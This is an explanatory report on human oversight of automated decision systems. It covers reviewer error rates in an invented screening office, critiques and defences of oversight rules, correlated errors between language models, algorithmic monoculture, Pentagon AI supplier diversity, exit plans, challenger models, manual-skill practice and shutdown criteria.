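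The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon *autonomous* if it can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous ones don't.

It is less clear whether the directive covers software that only recommends targets. A weapon that finds and prioritises possible targets for its operator counts as semi-autonomous, so the directive covers recommendations when they are part of a weapon. But it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and Maven does not fire anything. On the plainest reading, the directive does not cover Maven by itself. Someone could argue that it does, because the Pentagon's definition of a weapon system includes the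 equipment that goes with the weapon.

Settling that argument would change little. With Maven, a person selects the target, so the directive would at most treat the combination as semi-autonomous. It doesn't lay down how long that person must look or what evidence they must see. Nor does it settle whether 72 seconds per decision, the pace that the army's goal implies for a cell of twenty, would be appropriate. (Other rules still apply, including the law of war, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target.)

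### Which errors a reviewer can catch

The invented screening office follows the basic idea behind all these rules, because a person approves every flag before anyone acts on it. Each day its system flags 50 reports, 9 genuine and 41 false alarms, and misses one genuine report. Earlier sections generously assumed that analysts never misjudge a report they read. This section assumes instead that they reject 60% of the false alarms and wrongly reject 10% of the genuine flags.

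| Review | False alarms passed on | Genuine reports passed on | Threats lost, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 9 | 1 |
| Rejects 60% of false alarms | about 16 | 9 | 1 |
| Also rejects 10% of genuine flags | about 16 | about 8 | about 2 |
| Two such reviewers, who must both confirm | about 7 | about 7 | about 3 |
| Never makes a mistake | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With the fallible reviewer in the third row, 33% of the reports that go forward are genuine, up from 18% without review. The review spares about 25 people a day from being reported by mistake, but it also lowers the share of threats the office finds from 90% to 81%. It removes about 27 false alarms for every additional threat missed, so it is worthwhile only if missing a threat is less than about 27 times as bad as passing on a false alarm.

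Adding a second reviewer, as Article 14 requires for remote identification, shifts the balance further in the same direction. The figures in the fourth row assume that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If both misjudge the same reports, the second reviewer changes nothing. Parasuraman and Manzey also warn that people may put in less effort when they share a checking task.

In every row of the table, at most nine of the ten genuine reports go forward. The tenth never reaches a reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer couldn't send it forward.

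A formal description of this limit comes from Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, who borrow the idea of an *oracle machine* from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause and put a question to an outside source, here a person. They distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the planner presents one route, and the driver can only accept or reject it.
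- In *endpoint action*, it offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- In *involved interaction*, driver and planner work out the journey together, going back and forth over when to leave and where to stop.

The screening office's review is trivial monitoring, since an analyst can forward a flagged report or stop it but can't make the system bring up another. An analyst who could search all 1,000 reports, notice a pattern and ask for similar ones would be in an involved interaction and might find the missed report. Chiodo and colleagues think this arrangement has the most potential for safety. It also makes blame harder to assign, because the result comes from a long chain of human and machine steps. Their work classifies arrangements but doesn't measure how well people perform in them.

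Reviewers struggle to catch two other kinds of error even in the cases they do see. One is an error in data that the reviewer and the system share, as when a Spanish police officer and VioGén both depend on a frightened woman's incomplete answers. The other is an error in the rule itself. Many of Robodebt's false debts came from applying the averaging rule exactly as officials had written it, so a reviewer who checked only that the software had followed the rule would have approved them.

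### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021), who surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can do more harm than good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments want to use algorithms for serious decisions even though the algorithms make mistakes and can discriminate. Oversight policies respond by requiring a person to supervise the algorithm or make the final decision.
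2. This protects the public only if that person can tell good outputs from bad ones and correct the bad ones.
3. Research suggests that people usually can't. They accept wrong outputs and override right ones, and explanations of the output don't reliably help.
4. The policy therefore leaves most of the flaws in place while suggesting that someone has dealt with them. Agencies can then adopt systems they would otherwise find hard to defend.
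5. When somebody gets hurt, the reviewer appears to have made the decision. The agency that chose the system and the company that built it can avoid blame.

The second premise is hard to dispute, but the third is true only on average. Allegheny County's screeners caught some wrong scores and missed others, which gives both sides some support.

A 2016 court case illustrates the fourth premise. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending using a method its maker kept secret. The court required written warnings to accompany the scores. It justified the tool's use partly on the grounds that judges kept their discretion, although nobody had shown that judges could tell which scores were wrong. This is only one case, and nobody knows how many agencies would have given up an algorithm if they could not have promised human review.

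A 2018 crash in Arizona illustrates the fifth premise. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. US accident investigators criticised her, but they also found that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blame doesn't always fall on such a person, though. The Robodebt inquiry, for example, directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials.

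Green would replace human oversight with *institutional oversight*. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and have evidence that its proposed form of human review works. Then the public must be able to examine these justifications, and a democratic process must approve them before the agency can go ahead. Under this rule, the screening office would have had to test its reviewers before it bought the system, and would have discovered the 60% and the 10%. It might not have discovered the miss unless someone also tested the system on reports whose true status was already known.

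### The control problem

Better software would not necessarily make the people who review its decisions more useful. People supervise a system worst when it is good enough for them to trust but not good enough to work alone, which some philosophers and psychologists call the *control problem*. It combines complacency with the problems that Bainbridge described, such as fading attention and loss of skill.

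On this account, the danger is greatest when a system is somewhere between obviously poor and nearly perfect. Users stay alert when a system is obviously poor, and although they may stop paying attention to one that is nearly perfect, it leaves few errors for them to catch. Organisations are also most likely to promise that a person will check the results when a system falls between these extremes.

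Nobody knows how to keep people alert when they oversee a machine that is almost always right, but an organisation can avoid this control problem. It can use a plainly imperfect tool as a second opinion, or wait to adopt a system until it is more dependable than a skilled person. It can also automate only the parts of a task that software does almost perfectly, leaving people with real work on the rest.

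In 2018, New Zealand's public accident insurer designed its claims process so that software could approve simple claims but only a person could reject one. The insurer receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. The software checks that a claim is complete, tries to match it to a known type of accident, and estimates how likely staff would have been to accept it. Any claim the software does not approve goes to a person.

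A mistake by this software will mostly mean paying somebody who should have been refused, which costs money but doesn't leave an injured person without help. The screening office uses its reviewers the opposite way. They check for false alarms, its less harmful mistake, while the system alone decides which reports nobody reads.

An office that waits for a nearly perfect system also needs a way to recognise one. It may see outcomes only for cases that were decided a certain way (the selective labels problem), which could lead it to conclude too early that its system can safely run alone.

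### Replies in defence of human review

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of the criticism. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions that organisations make, including that a system will hand difficult cases to a person, that staff with a formal right to override it will feel free to do so, and that explanations always improve oversight. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their choices became less accurate when they got a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

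The EDPS still wants human review, but under better conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the group, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared questions from their superiors. This is evidence of bad management as much as of human weakness. Where managers banned changes, we can't tell what advisers would have done if they had been free to make them.

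The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to use both, and intentions that fit the job. A reviewer who mainly wants to meet a quota fails the last condition even if the other three hold.

Defenders can also point out that Article 14 directs oversight in particular at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. An agency that relied on its reviewers to make up for an inaccurate system would therefore be misusing the article. This answers part of Green's fourth premise, at least as the law is written.

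Human review can also be defended as a way to handle appeals, because people who contest a decision bring facts that the system never had. The invented student in the Robodebt example could have explained when she worked, and an officer could have cancelled the debt in minutes. An appeal gives the reviewer independent information, and the lack of it is a main weakness of routine checks. But appeals help only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it.

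Even a person who can only stop a system may prevent a disaster. Chiodo and colleagues criticise such arrangements but accept that stopping the system can be a crucial safety role.

Green could agree with most of these replies. The remaining disagreement is largely about who must prove that human oversight works, and how. Green would require an agency to show that its reviewers are effective before it relies on them, whereas neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch. EDPS is somewhat closer to Green's position. It describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that would make organisations justify a system in detailed reports, rotate the people who supervise it and publish the results of tests of human oversight.

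### Whether people and AI do better together

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

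The result depended on who was better to start with. Two of the tasks they discuss show the pattern:

| Share of answers that were right | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people who had the AI's help still did worse than the AI alone because they rejected some of its correct answers. In the bird task, people knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong. Across the experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing, though few experiments tested creative tasks.

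This is a problem for oversight laws because organisations often install a system when they believe it outperforms their staff, and those are the conditions in which adding a person tended to reduce accuracy. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if they stop the worst errors, since the average gives an absurd mistake the same weight as a marginal one. The experiments also predate the current generation of models, and their short, low-stakes tasks are a poor guide to what an experienced official does.

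More recently, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests. A rule that relies on employees to correct discrimination may therefore achieve little if the discrimination benefits their employer.

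The Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening had a more encouraging result. Two radiologists normally read each X-ray. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one in which software first scored the images, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the second method found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading.

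In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every image, including those the software rated safe, and so could catch cases it missed. The software's rating determined only how much human attention each image got. In the screening office, by contrast, nobody reads a report that gets a low score. The trial had no software-only group, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

### When a review can work

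Reviewers need enough time for the kind of judgement they are making. As EDPS notes, it takes longer to decide whether a driver in a photograph is breaking the law than to confirm that the photograph shows a driver. In an eight-hour day, each of the office's four analysts has about 38 minutes per flag. If the system began to flag 200 reports a day and the office hired nobody, they would have less than ten minutes per flag. The process would formally be the same, because a person would still approve every flag.

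They also need information that doesn't come from the system. EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the output, as some radiologists do. Hiding the score wouldn't achieve this in the screening office, because analysts know that every report they see has been flagged. But the office could mix in 50 unflagged reports each day, without labels. Analysts would then have to judge each report on its contents, and would occasionally find one that the system had missed. The unflagged reports would take up half of their reading time, which an organisation that bought the system to save time may not accept.

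A right to override does little good if people suffer for using it, as the Polish advisers found. The office can reduce the personal consequences of a mistaken override by asking analysts for a written reason both when they accept a flag and when they reject one. It can also leave override rates out of performance reviews. Managers must want the corrections too, because the Joint Research Centre's professionals seem to have followed their employer's interests without being told to.

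Practice with real failures seems to help more than warnings about them. The EDPS cites research in which people who encountered a system's mistakes during training showed less automation bias afterwards. Airports also keep testing security screeners on the job. Software occasionally adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a bag, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught it.

The screening office could do the same by planting five false alarms a day and removing them before anyone acted on them. After 20 working days it would have 100 results. If analysts had rejected 60 of the planted reports, their true rejection rate for false alarms would probably be between 50% and 70%, provided the planted reports were as hard to judge as real ones.

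Finally, the office has to record overrides and find out whether they were right. The override rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone reviews flags. The fallible reviewer described earlier rejects about 51% of them. Someone who tossed a coin for each flag would reject 50%, but would discard four or five genuine reports a day instead of one. The office couldn't tell the two apart from its files, which don't show whether the threat in a rejected report was real. If a second analyst thoroughly investigated five randomly chosen rejected reports a day, they would find a genuine one about every six days among the fallible reviewer's rejections and almost every day among the coin-tosser's.

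## Second sources, exit plans and practice without the system

Better review makes an office's flags more reliable, but it doesn't help when the system stops, and it can't find threats the system missed. To deal with those problems, the office needs a second source of decisions, a way to leave its supplier, or people who can still do the work. These measures are easy to cut because they cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

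### How much a second source adds

Suppose the screening office buys a second system, and its analysts now read any report that either system flags. Each system misses a genuine report with probability p. The correlation ρ measures how far they miss the same ones. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The chance that both miss a given threat is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first part is the risk if errors were unrelated, and the second is the extra risk from shared blind spots. The table uses p = 0.1 and ten genuine reports a day.

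| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both miss a threat | Threats lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | one every ten days |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about one every three days |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about one every two days |
| 1 | 10% | one a day, as with a single system |

The second system also adds false alarms. If it also flags 50 reports a day, the four analysts may have to read about 90 instead of 50. The office could avoid this by reading only the reports that both systems flag, but it would miss 19% of threats if the systems' errors were unrelated, and 14.5% if ρ was 0.5.

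### How often language models make the same mistakes

Buying the second model from a different company does not make its errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers on 400 test items. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The formula gives a similar result. With p = 0.08, two such models would both be wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

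A shared supplier seems to explain little of the correlation between models' errors. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated for models from different companies (0.42) as for Google's Gemini models (0.40). In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of questions and found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 between models from different companies, only slightly below those for models from the same company.

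Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This is a different measure from ρ, so it can't take ρ's place in the formula. On questions with three wrong options, chance would give 33% agreement, but the average pair of models agreed 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on almost every question that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

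The correlation between models varies a lot with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of that 0.77 is unavoidable, because a real surprise makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while the weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another. That study measured how far answers deviated from a standard, not missed threats.

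An office therefore has to measure ρ on its own cases. It could run both systems on 200 past threats. If each system missed 20 and their errors were unrelated, about 2 threats would be missed by both. If both missed the same 11, the correlation would be 0.5. This test leaves out threats that nobody found, which may be the ones both systems are worst at spotting.

### Adding more models

For n sources with the same correlation between every pair, statisticians often express the independent evidence they provide as

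n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. However many similar models the office adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.8. (Hossain and colleagues caution that this number doesn't predict how accurate a vote among the models would be.)

Correlations between pairs of sources also may not show how often all the sources fail at once. Suppose three systems each miss 10 of 100 threats, and any two of them have 4 misses in common. The correlation between any two systems' misses is then 0.33. All three systems could be missing the same 4 threats, or each pair could share a different 4, in which case no threat gets past all three.

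Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems and found that all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. He had estimated the rate at 2.3% from the pairwise correlations. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a faulty answer key would look the same as a shared failure. Still, his result is a good reason to count joint failures directly rather than estimate them from pairwise correlations.

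Letting several models vote may be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote doesn't identify which one.

It is better to use a second model to find cases where the two models disagree, and send those to a person. A weaker model can be more useful for this than a strong one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. The table combines their average figures using a version of the formula for unequal error rates. In it, the first model is wrong in 8% of cases.

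| Second model | Both wrong | Cases where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, wrong in 8% of cases | 4.8% | 6% |
| Small open model, wrong in 34% of cases | 3.6% | 35% |

The weak model leaves fewer hidden errors, but somebody has to settle disagreements in over a third of cases, so an office with four analysts may reasonably choose the strong model. For similar reasons, a person who reads the original reports without seeing the score may be a better check than a second model. That person may be less accurate overall but still catch more of the first model's errors.

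### Whether sharing one algorithm makes decisions worse

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Critics usually worry that an unexpected shock will make them all fail together. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each user's own method.

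In their model, two firms choose in random order, and each hires one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rely on its own recruiters, who rank applicants independently of the other firm's recruiters, or on an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

Say there are three applicants, one excellent and two useless. The algorithm ranks them perfectly 70% of the time and randomly otherwise. Each firm's recruiters rank them perfectly 50% of the time and randomly otherwise.

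When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses first hires the excellent applicant 80% of the time. When it doesn't, the ranking was random, so the other firm, using the same list, has only an even chance of hiring that applicant. Together they hire the excellent applicant 90% of the time. When both firms use their own recruiters, the first firm succeeds only 67% of the time, but when it fails, the other firm's recruiters make a fresh judgement and succeed 75% of the time. Together the firms then hire the excellent applicant 92% of the time.

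| Methods the two firms use | Chance that one of them hires the excellent applicant |
|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 90% |
| Both use recruiters | 92% |
| One uses each | 95% |

Each firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if two conditions hold, then however accurate recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's top choice must on average be better than its second choice. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Not every more accurate algorithm has the effect, and in the example it disappears once the algorithm's ranking is perfect more than 75% of the time.

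A single organisation can avoid this trap because it makes both choices and could pick the 95% arrangement. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a committee that needs to fill two posts. Under their first condition, the committee should meet again and re-rank the remaining applicants before the second hire. The same could hold for a tax office that chooses audits one after another from a common pool. Re-ranking matters less in the screening office, where forwarding one report doesn't take a place from another.

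In a 2026 reply, Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates to test their claim that one combined algorithm can match several separate ones. (Raghavan worked on both papers.) An algorithm that averaged every firm's estimate picked the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. Averaging 25 estimates cuts the typical error to a fifth of a single estimate's if the errors are independent, but only to 72% if they have a correlation of 0.5, so combining similar models helps much less.

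Their argument applies fairly well to a single organisation, which can combine its own systems without persuading rivals to share data. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that combining human judgements means continuing to collect them, which may defeat the purpose of automating. Combining systems also doesn't protect against outages, since a combined system can fail as a whole.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection that monoculture may explore too little the most compelling. If an algorithm gives someone a poor score early on, nobody hires that person, so nobody learns that the score was wrong. They prove that, in a simple model, groups that learn separately are more likely to identify the better of two options than one group that shares everything. The screening office has this problem with its unflagged reports, and reading a random sample of them is a form of exploration.

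Competition limits the damage in a market, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom others overlook. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. This protection is missing inside a single organisation, where no competitor reads the reports that the screening office ignores.

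### The Pentagon's several suppliers

In spring 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Pentagon promises an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

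*The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, describes the Pentagon's eight AI suppliers as providing different layers of the technology. OpenAI and Google provide leading models, Nvidia provides computing hardware, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon help to run AI at scale. The eight are therefore not all alternatives to one another. If OpenAI withdrew, for example, Oracle's data centres couldn't replace its model.

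Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported in August that staff can now choose between three models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified service. But a choice of models does not guarantee a backup for each task. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, told Nextgov/FCW that officials want to replace Anthropic "with four model providers", according to Defense One. He expects different models to suit coding, supply chains and targeting. If each task goes to the model that does it best, the Pentagon could have four suppliers and still depend on one of them for targeting.

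A real backup needs security approval, connections to the same data as the main system, and users who have practised with it. This is a lot of work on classified systems, and Federal News Network acknowledges that having several suppliers makes integration and coordination harder. The Pentagon may be able to speed up approval. The head of a small company, EdgeRunner AI, told Military Times that the military had offered a route to classified approval in three months instead of the usual 18 or more. Faster approval would make any supplier easier to replace, provided that the checks are still as thorough.

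Even with good backups for every model, Maven's users would still depend on the platform.

| What goes wrong | Whether several models inside Maven help |
|---|---|
| One model's supplier withdraws | Yes, if another approved model already does the same task |
| One model gives a wrong answer | Partly, if someone compares the answers and the errors differ |
| A data feed is wrong | Little, because every model may use the same feed |
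| Maven goes down | No |
| Palantir raises its price or ends the contract | No |

The policy therefore removes much of the dependence on any one model supplier, at least where the backups work, but little of the dependence on Maven. It may not yet have reduced even the dependence on suppliers. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and cited reports that it was relying more on OpenAI. The military could test both dependencies by switching off the main model without warning during an exercise, and then Maven itself.

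### Exit plans and contract terms

An exit plan is a tested procedure for leaving a system or supplier without stopping the work. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions.

Under Article 28 of DORA, a firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming service to its customers. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move its data and services to another supplier or back in-house. It must also document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. For important services, DORA requires contracts to include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves.

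Testing an exit plan requires staff time, test environments and possibly a second supplier on standby. A cheaper test can miss the real difficulties. Managers who talk through the plan in a meeting may find that a telephone number is out of date, but not that the exported data is unreadable. In a better test, staff export the data, load it into the alternative system and complete real cases there.

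The test also has to cover tasks that come up rarely. A one-day trial of AccComp's new platform would probably not have revealed the missing tax function, but a trial that included a past year's tax reports might have.

Exit plans can also fail when many firms use them at the same time. If fifty banks plan to move from one cloud company to another, each plan might work on its own, but the second company may not have room for all fifty. DORA does require firms to consider whether they rely too much on one supplier, and it lets EU authorities oversee the most critical suppliers directly.

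In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-22, in which it told US federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. They are to do this through contract terms on matters such as knowledge transfer, data and model portability, licensing and clear pricing. Such terms could solve some of the ownership problems that make old systems expensive to leave.

But an organisation can have the right to take its data and still be unable to use it. The screening office, for example, could own every report and score but have nobody who can read raw reports. The memo also exempts national security systems, so it would not normally cover Maven's use on classified networks.

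### Challenger models

Banks have long compared the model in use with a challenger model. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that called this *benchmarking*. The regulators advised banks to investigate differences between a model and its benchmark. They also warned that close agreement could give false comfort, and that a difference did not prove the main model wrong, because the benchmark was only another estimate.

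Agreement between the main model and the challenger can mislead if they tend to miss the same threats. If each model misses a proportion p of threats and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the probability that the challenger also misses a threat that the main model missed is p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 10%, this probability is 10% when ρ is 0 and 55% when ρ is 0.5. In the second case, the challenger would catch only 45% of the threats that the main model missed.

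The office would also have to investigate reports that only the challenger flagged. If it discarded them because the main system had given them low scores, it would never learn which system was right. A challenger trained on the office's own files would be less reliable, because those files record past misses as harmless reports.

SR 11-7 called for *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from people with the knowledge, incentives and influence to get a model changed. A bank that pays for a good challenger model may waste the money if the people who run it report to the manager whose bonus depends on the main model.

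### Practice without the system

Airline pilots normally use the autopilot for most of a flight, so they have to deliberately practise flying by hand. In 2013 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to do so, in training and on suitable ordinary flights. After an Asiana airliner crashed at San Francisco that year, killing three people, US accident investigators recommended that the airline change its policy to allow more manual flying.

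Practice without the system could miss the skills people have lost if it covers only hand movements or only arithmetic. In a 2014 study, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, but the result resembles what happened at AccComp, where accountants had lost track of which steps their work required.

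An organisation can bring back a method it has given up, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation, the practice of working out a ship's position from the sun, moon and stars. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on the subject in 1998. Satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. In 2015 the academy restored some teaching because of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellite signals. A position worked out from the stars may be off by a mile or two, which is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a harbour in fog.

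The Navy was lucky that the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill, partly because its students needed it for their licence exams. An organisation with a unique method, like the screening office, can't count on anyone else to preserve that method. The new naval course also lasted only a few hours. That is enough to learn how a method works, but cadets would need regular practice at sea to rely on it in an emergency.

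The screening office could practise on yesterday's reports without missing any threats. Once a month, its four analysts would read 200 of them without seeing the scores, then compare their choices with the system's. This would take about 5% of their time and preserve the skill, but four people still couldn't read 1,000 reports on the day the system stopped.

The office could train sixteen people who work elsewhere in the organisation as reserves and have each practise one day a month. Those sixteen days add up to less than one full-time post. If the reserves were as good as the old analysts, the office could go back to reading everything within a day or so. But their managers would have to release them at once, and an event that disrupted the screening system might leave those managers needing them too.

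A drill can also mislead if everyone knows the date, because managers can clear the day's work and bring in their best people. An unannounced drill tests the fallback better but carries more risk. A cautious office could start with old reports, then switch the system off for an hour with extra staff on hand, and only later try a full day.

### Expiry dates and shutdown criteria

An organisation can approve a system for two years and require it to stop unless somebody renews it. The expiry date means that a manager who wants to keep the system has to show that it still works, where otherwise a manager who wants to end it would have to make the case for change. The drawbacks are regular reviews and some uncertainty for staff and suppliers.

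In *When Not to Automate* (2026), Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica of the bank Santander's AI lab offer one way to set review dates. Their procedure scores each role from 0 to 1 on four risks, including lost knowledge and reduced resilience, and generally blocks full automation if any score reaches 0.70. It then projects the scores one, three and five years ahead. In their example, a role's regulatory risk is 0.62 and rises by 0.05 a year. The role passes today, but its score would reach 0.77 by the third year, so the bank may automate the role only if it reviews the decision by then. The procedure also requires a quarterly review of every automated role.

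The idea is sensible, but Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have applied it only to stylised cases, with weights that the lab's staff agreed among themselves. Some of the settings look too generous. For example, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores 0.61 for resilience and passes that check, although the UK version fails a later check on regulation. The procedure also assumes that resilience risk falls each year as AI gets more reliable. On Bainbridge's argument, the risk could rise instead, because people get less practice at doing the work themselves when the system rarely fails.

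An expiry date makes little difference if the organisation has no other system to use. The Post Office, for example, recently extended its Horizon contract with Fujitsu while the replacement wasn't ready. The review therefore has to come early enough to build or buy an alternative. If that takes three years, an organisation that waits until six months before the contract ends can only extend it.

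Shutdown criteria are similar but depend on performance instead of the calendar. Before installing the system, the screening office might decide to switch it off if a daily random sample of 50 unflagged reports turns up five or more missed threats in 30 days. A system that misses one threat a day would meet this criterion in about 2% of 30-day periods, and one that misses five a day would meet it in about 90%.

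Fixing the number in advance makes it harder for managers who have staked their reputations on the system to explain away bad results, but it can't make them follow the rule if doing so would cause more harm. Suppose the system now misses five of the ten daily threats. With only four analysts, the office would find two a day without it, so switching it off would mean missing three more, and a manager would be right to break the rule. With twelve practised readers, the office would find six a day, and switching the system off would be the better choice.

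The office should therefore base its threshold on what the fallback can do, and test that in drills. Someone other than the system's manager should have the power to enforce the threshold. A rule to stop Robodebt after a fixed number of tribunal rulings against income averaging might have ended the scheme years earlier, but only if an outside body had counted the rulings.
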